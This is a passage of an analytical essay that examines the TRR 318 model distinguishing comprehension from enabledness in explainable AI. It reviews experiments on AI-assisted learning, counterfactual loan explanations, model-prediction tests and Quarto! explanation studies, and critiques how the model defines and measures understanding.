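Not every experiment finds a loss. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI assistance did not significantly affect scores on a short quiz about code (p = .982). This may be because the assistant was meant to help people understand code, whereas in the other experiments it could write the code for them.

Poor performance without AI can also come from giving up. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized trials with 1,222 people. In the reading trial, participants who had just lost access to an AI assistant solved 76% of the test questions and skipped 8%, while those who had never had it solved 89% and skipped 1%. An evaluator who sees someone fail a transfer task therefore has to find out whether that person tried.

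### Where the model records mistakes

In the group's model, an understanding can be both deep and false. Buschmeier and colleagues expect people to form false ideas as they learn, for example when novices experiment with a loop without knowing the theory and build an incorrect model of it. But the diagram's axes show only how deep an understanding is, so a person with an elaborate false theory appears in the same place as one with an elaborate true theory.

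In the bottle song, such a mistake can stay hidden until the last line. Suppose a learner believes that the computer checks the condition continuously and leaves the loop the moment it fails, when in fact it checks only before each verse. This learner can start the song at 77 bottles, explain why it ends and predict every line except the last. They expect the song to stop as soon as the counter reaches 0, before the computer prints "0 bottles on the wall". A tester who never asks about that line will rate the learner's comprehension as deep.

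Setting aside the debate about knowledge creates a problem here. Most philosophers hold that nobody can know something false. If understanding is knowing, and knowledge must be true, then false comprehension isn't comprehension, however deep it seems. Buschmeier and colleagues avoid this by treating knowledge as partly subjective. Their example is the belief that the earth is at the centre of the universe, which people once shared as "knowledge" (the quotation marks are theirs). That may be a sensible way to describe what learners believe, but an evaluator also needs to know whether those beliefs are correct.

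Speith and colleagues partly require correctness, because predictions and assessments must be accurate to count. But a false theory can still yield accurate predictions over a limited range, as the learner's does for every line but the last. The remedy in either account is to include cases where the likely mistakes lead to wrong answers.

### Individual minds and joint explanations

The group's wider theory holds that explainer and explainee construct understanding together, but the four fields describe one person's mind. In their closing discussion, Buschmeier and colleagues concede that they prioritized individual cognition and left out social processes, although gender, class, race, age and other group memberships affect what people find relevant and which technologies they can use.

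They reply that the model also needs a social dimension. Explainers, whether people or AI systems, should take into account inequalities between groups, unequal access to resources and the positions people hold. Following the XAI researchers Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl, the group also calls for a "reflective understanding" that questions the field's assumptions and considers people the field tends to exclude. But the group doesn't say how any of this would change the four fields or a person's place in them.

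The model can still be useful to a theory of co-construction. In the framework by Rohlfing and colleagues, explainers have to estimate what the explainee currently understands, so they need some description of an individual's understanding. The evidence for the estimate often comes from the interaction. Buschmeier and colleagues cite a study of dental training in which students said they understood a procedure, but their supervisors could tell that they didn't from how they moved to look into a patient's mouth. The supervisors were judging each student's own understanding, even though they could judge it only by working alongside them.

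Enabledness is also less individual than the diagram suggests. The group counts colleagues and chatbots among the resources that a deeply enabled person uses well. If a programmer can solve a problem only with a particular colleague's help, the ability belongs to the two of them and may disappear when the colleague leaves. An evaluator would have to record who and what was available during the test, because the same person could be rated deeply enabled one day and barely enabled the next.

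## How the model has been applied, tested and received

A designer who accepts Buschmeier and colleagues' model has to find out which form and depth of understanding a user needs, explain to that level, and check whether the user has reached it. In the article's one worked example of an AI decision, a bank loan, the system does none of this, so the user has to do it.

### A refused loan

In the case, a client applies for a loan on a bank's website, where an automated system makes the decision. The website offers counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the decision. To get them, the client asks contrastive questions, such as why the bank refused the loan instead of granting it. The client already knows how to ask such questions but knows little about lending, and so starts with shallow comprehension and shallow enabledness.

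First, the client enters personal details, including income and credit score, and the loan's amount, term, interest rate and purpose. Buschmeier and colleagues think the client already learns something from this step, because the decision probably depends on the details in the form.

The system refuses the loan, and the client asks about income, amount, term and purpose. The article gives no figures, but suppose the client wanted €20,000 over three years. The client might learn that the bank would have agreed if they earned €600 more a month, and that it would have lent them €14,000 on their current income. By asking further, they might learn that it would also have lent €18,000 over four years. They would then know that the inputs interact and that small changes to several of them may work better than a large change to one, which is deeper comprehension in the model's terms.

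By trying more values, the client gets better at predicting the decision, which Buschmeier and colleagues count as deeper enabledness. The client can tell which loans they could get, and which personal circumstances would have to change to get the original loan. Buschmeier and colleagues say this gives the client agency, which seems too generous if the client has no way of earning another €600 a month. The client also hasn't learned whether the bank's criteria are reasonable, which would matter to anyone who wanted to dispute the refusal.

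The client must be able to interpret the explanations and use them systematically from the start. Someone might read every counterfactual correctly but change three inputs at once and not know which one made the difference. Many loan applicants presumably lack both skills. Buschmeier and colleagues write that in such a system the responsibility for understanding rests entirely with the client. They would prefer an interactive system that adapts its explanations and scaffolds the client's understanding, which could mean suggesting which input to vary next.

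### Nods and follow-up questions

To adapt in this way, a system needs evidence of what the client has understood. Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish subjective understanding (how well people think they have understood) from objective understanding (how well they actually have). They expect the two to differ, since people have misconceptions and don't know what they are missing. They also think people misjudge their comprehension more than their enabledness, though they offer no data for this. The claim is plausible because a failed action is hard to overlook. A client who expects approval and gets a refusal learns of the mistake at once, but can go for years with a wrong idea of the bank's reasons.

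The group sorts evidence of understanding into claims and demonstrations. Claims include a nod, an "mm-hm" and a high score in a satisfaction survey. They are weak evidence because people who have misunderstood make them just as readily, and some people nod only to be polite or to move on. Demonstrations include correct actions and follow-up questions that depend on having understood. A client who asks, "Could I keep the amount if I took five years?" has probably grasped that the loan's term and amount are linked. Even a correct action isn't conclusive. A single correct prediction of whether the bank will approve or refuse means little, because a client who guesses has a fair chance of being right.

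Asking people directly can influence their answers, and the group considers this more likely the more complex and detailed the question is. For example, asking "Do you see that a longer term makes approval more likely?" gives people the knowledge it is supposed to test.

### Predicting what a model will do

The article cites an experiment by Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues that measures enabledness, reported in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (2024). They recruited 200 people online and analysed data from 107, most of whom knew little about machine learning. These participants learned about a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from attributes such as age, occupation and investment gains.

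The experiment had three phases. In the first, participants judged ten people's incomes by intuition. In the second, they made a guess about each of ten altered profiles, saw the model's prediction with explanations, and then predicted the model's output for a slightly different profile. The 53 participants in the interactive group chose questions from a list and got explanations as answers in a chat window. The 54 in the static group got all the explanations at once in a report. In the third phase, both groups returned to the original ten people and predicted the model's output for them without help.

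The groups did not differ significantly in intuition (p = 0.39), but the interactive group predicted the model better at the end (p = 0.004). However, that group didn't rate its own understanding significantly higher and wasn't significantly more confident. An evaluator who only asked participants how well they understood would have missed this benefit.

In the interactive group, people who asked more questions about single attributes predicted the model's behaviour better (r = 0.51). They chose their own questions, so this correlation doesn't show that the questions improved their predictions. The best predictors mostly asked what would happen if one attribute changed and the rest stayed the same, much as the loan client does. But both the best and the worst predictors rated these questions as the least useful.

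The way participants were excluded weakens the main result. Mindlin and colleagues included a meaningless attribute, "Work Life Balance", as an attention check and excluded participants who justified their final predictions with it. But a participant who relies on an irrelevant attribute may have paid attention and misunderstood the model. Excluding such people after they have seen the explanations removes some of the failures that the study should count. The two groups ended up almost equal in size, which is mildly reassuring, but 93 of 200 participants is a large loss.

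It is also debatable whether the final score measures enabledness. Mindlin and colleagues say it can be seen as a measure of deep enabledness. Participants had to manage without explanations, which fits the four-field model's account of depth. But they had already seen the same ten people and practised on altered versions of them, so they didn't have to transfer much to new situations.

Buschmeier and colleagues don't classify prediction consistently either. They treat working out what a changed program would print as deeper comprehension in the bottle song example, but treat working out what a changed application would produce as enabledness in the loan example. Either classification can be right, depending on how the participant predicts. One participant may predict correctly from a rule they could state, such as "a large investment gain means over $50,000", which is comprehension. Another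 may have a feel for the profiles that they can't put into words, which is closer to enabledness. Both would get the same score, but an evaluator could tell them apart by scoring their reasons as well as their predictions. A further task could ask participants to find the smallest change to a profile that reverses the prediction, which the loan client needs to be able to do.

### Two studies that measure both

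Mindlin and colleagues belong to TRR 318, but the prediction test to which they applied the group's term is consistent with several theories. Two later studies from the centre test comprehension and enabledness separately.

The first comes from research on how people explain technical objects. TRR 318's *Between Function and Meaning* reports an earlier finding from the centre's project A04 that explainers take their listeners' interests into account but still talk mainly about how the object works. In *Bridging the Dual Nature*, Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026) then varied the content of the explanation to see what difference it makes. They used the board game Quarto!, in which players try to line up four pieces that share a property, such as being tall or hollow, and choose the piece their opponent must place next.

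Student assistants, who posed as ordinary participants, explained the game to 104 people who didn't know it. In one condition they concentrated on its "architecture" (pieces and rules), in another on its "relevance" (goals and strategy), and in a third they connected the two. Agree-or-disagree questions then measured participants' comprehension, and six multiple-choice questions about pictured game situations measured their enabledness.

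Terfloth and colleagues expected explanations of architecture to produce more comprehension and explanations of relevance to produce more enabledness, but found neither effect. They also expected the connected explanations to improve both comprehension and enabledness, but found an advantage only for enabledness, and only when they compared the connected group with the other two combined (p = .030). A comparison of all three groups was not significant (p = .087).

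Terfloth and colleagues conclude that connecting architecture with relevance particularly helps people act. The evidence for this is thin. As they report, the result is no longer significant (p = .111) if two participants who failed an attention check stay in the analysis. The six enabledness questions also had low internal consistency (α = .49), which means that people who did well on one often did badly on another. The group that received the connected explanation also scored slightly higher on comprehension, by 0.20 standard deviations compared with 0.46 for enabledness. Only the enabledness difference was significant, but that doesn't establish that the two effects differ, so the study can't show that comprehension and enabledness respond to different kinds of explanation.

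In the second study, *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2025), the language model Llama 3.1 explained Quarto!, sleep or black holes to people in chats of up to 15 minutes. The analysis covered 277 participants. The model had only a brief instruction to explain for one group and detailed instructions to monitor and scaffold for the other.

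Participants found the model with detailed instructions more co-constructive (4.1 against 3.7 on a five-point scale), but the two groups did not differ significantly in objective understanding. Participants who used that model answered 74.6% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 75.1% in the other group, and 69.5% of the enabledness questions, compared with 67.0%. Subjective comprehension rose by 1.3 points in both groups. Fichtel and colleagues tested objective understanding only after the chat, so it is unclear how much of that rise was justified. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a current model might follow the same instructions much better.

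The black-hole questions raise a difficulty for the model. Fichtel and colleagues define enabledness as the ability to perform actions in the domain of the topic, but a lay person can only reason about black holes. Questions that test such reasoning are hard to distinguish from questions that test comprehension.

### One pair of terms, several definitions

The centre's researchers use the same two words, but they don't define or test them in the same way:

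| Source | Comprehension | Enabledness | Test of enabledness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terfloth and colleagues | Knowledge of architecture, relevance and how they connect | Ability to apply that knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on game situations |
| Fichtel and colleagues | Understanding of the topic | Ability to act in the topic's domain | Five questions |
| Mindlin and colleagues | Deeper knowledge of how a system works | Similar to being able to operate a system | Predictions of a model's output |
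| TRR 318's glossary | A deeper awareness that leads to a broader understanding | Help with making choices or taking actions | None |

If enabledness is the ability to apply what one comprehends, as Terfloth and colleagues define it, nobody can be enabled without comprehension, and the claim that the two are intertwined is true by definition. The glossary in the centre's 2025 brochure defines comprehension as deep, so "shallow comprehension" would be a contradiction. Its wording stays close to that of the funding proposal, while the brochure's page on the synthesis group uses "knowing that" and "knowing how". The research infrastructure project, INF, also kept the older vocabulary. *Towards a Framework for Assessing Explanation Quality*, L3S's description of that project, calls an explanation successful if it achieves the intended form of understanding, and lists the forms as "enabling, comprehension".

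Other researchers at the centre divide understanding differently. The TRR 318 web page *Project A01* lists the group's article among the publications of the centre's project on adaptive explanation. But when the project's researchers evaluated their own system in *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026), they reported "general" and "deep" understanding. The system explains Quarto! while estimating the user's knowledge, expertise, cognitive load, attentiveness and cooperativeness. The test combined knowledge questions with game scenarios, the same two kinds of question that Terfloth and colleagues used for comprehension and enabledness.

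The 199 participants were divided among three versions of the system. Those who used the fully adaptive version scored higher than those who got a fixed explanation on both general (p = .028) and deep understanding (p = .036), but again did not differ significantly in subjective understanding. The fully adaptive explanation took almost twice as many turns as the fixed one, so some of the gain may come from hearing more. A version that adapted only to the user's knowledge was just as long as the fully adaptive one and did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the experiment doesn't show whether the additional estimates help.

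Researchers who study monitoring need categories that an observer can apply from moment to moment. *Gaze as Evidence for Common Grounding* (2026) draws on MUNDEX, a set of recordings of people explaining a board game in German. Explainers and explainees watched their own recordings and judged whether the explainee had understood, partly understood, not understood or misunderstood at a given point. Of the 807 judgements analysed, 97 (about one in eight) were of misunderstanding. The four-field model has no category for misunderstanding, but it does distinguish a player who can't state a rule from one who can't use it, which MUNDEX's categories don't.

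Researchers in project C01, on "healthy distrust", want explanations to help people notice when an AI system may be wrong, so that they can use it without trusting it blindly. None of these experiments tests that ability. Roel Visser, a computer scientist in the project, says in the TRR 318 brochure that a bad film recommendation hardly matters but that errors in finance or self-driving cars do. Buschmeier and colleagues include healthy distrust in their account of high comprehension and enabledness. But the only one of these experiments about an AI model's decisions, by Mindlin and colleagues, did not distinguish between the model's correct and incorrect predictions. A participant could get a perfect score by reproducing the model's mistakes without recognising any of them.

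### Reception and the second funding phase

Heike Buhl says in the same brochure that the group's findings "have been very well received" and that research proposals have referred extensively to its concept. This is the centre's own account, and outsiders can't easily check it because funding proposals are rarely public. Buhl doesn't say whether the proposals came from other institutions.

There seem to be few published applications by researchers with no connection to the centre, and little published criticism of the model. The journal version is recent, and outsiders may see little need for new terms, since Mindlin and colleagues introduce enabledness by comparing it to "functional understanding", an established term for knowing enough about a system to operate it. The two studies that measure both forms of understanding are not independent tests, because the model's twenty authors include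 four of the six people who wrote *Bridging the Dual Nature* and four of the twelve who wrote the study with Llama.

TRR 318's second funding phase began in January 2026, and its main theme is context. Katharina Rohlfing, the centre's speaker, says an explanation's relevance depends on factors including the user, the task, the environment and previous interactions. The centre's researchers plan to use large language models in many projects, though they have judged current ones interactive but not co-constructive. According to Paderborn University's project description *TRR 318-2*, the adaptive explanation project will run until June 2029 and study how partners see themselves and their roles, and how they talk about the conversation itself. The description mentions neither comprehension nor enabledness.

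Buhl hopes that the synthesis group will continue and investigate how to measure understanding. It could start with a problem from the Quarto! study, in which many participants got nearly everything right on some comprehension questions. This left little room for one explanation to do better than another, so Terfloth and colleagues recommend asking harder questions and explaining something more complex.
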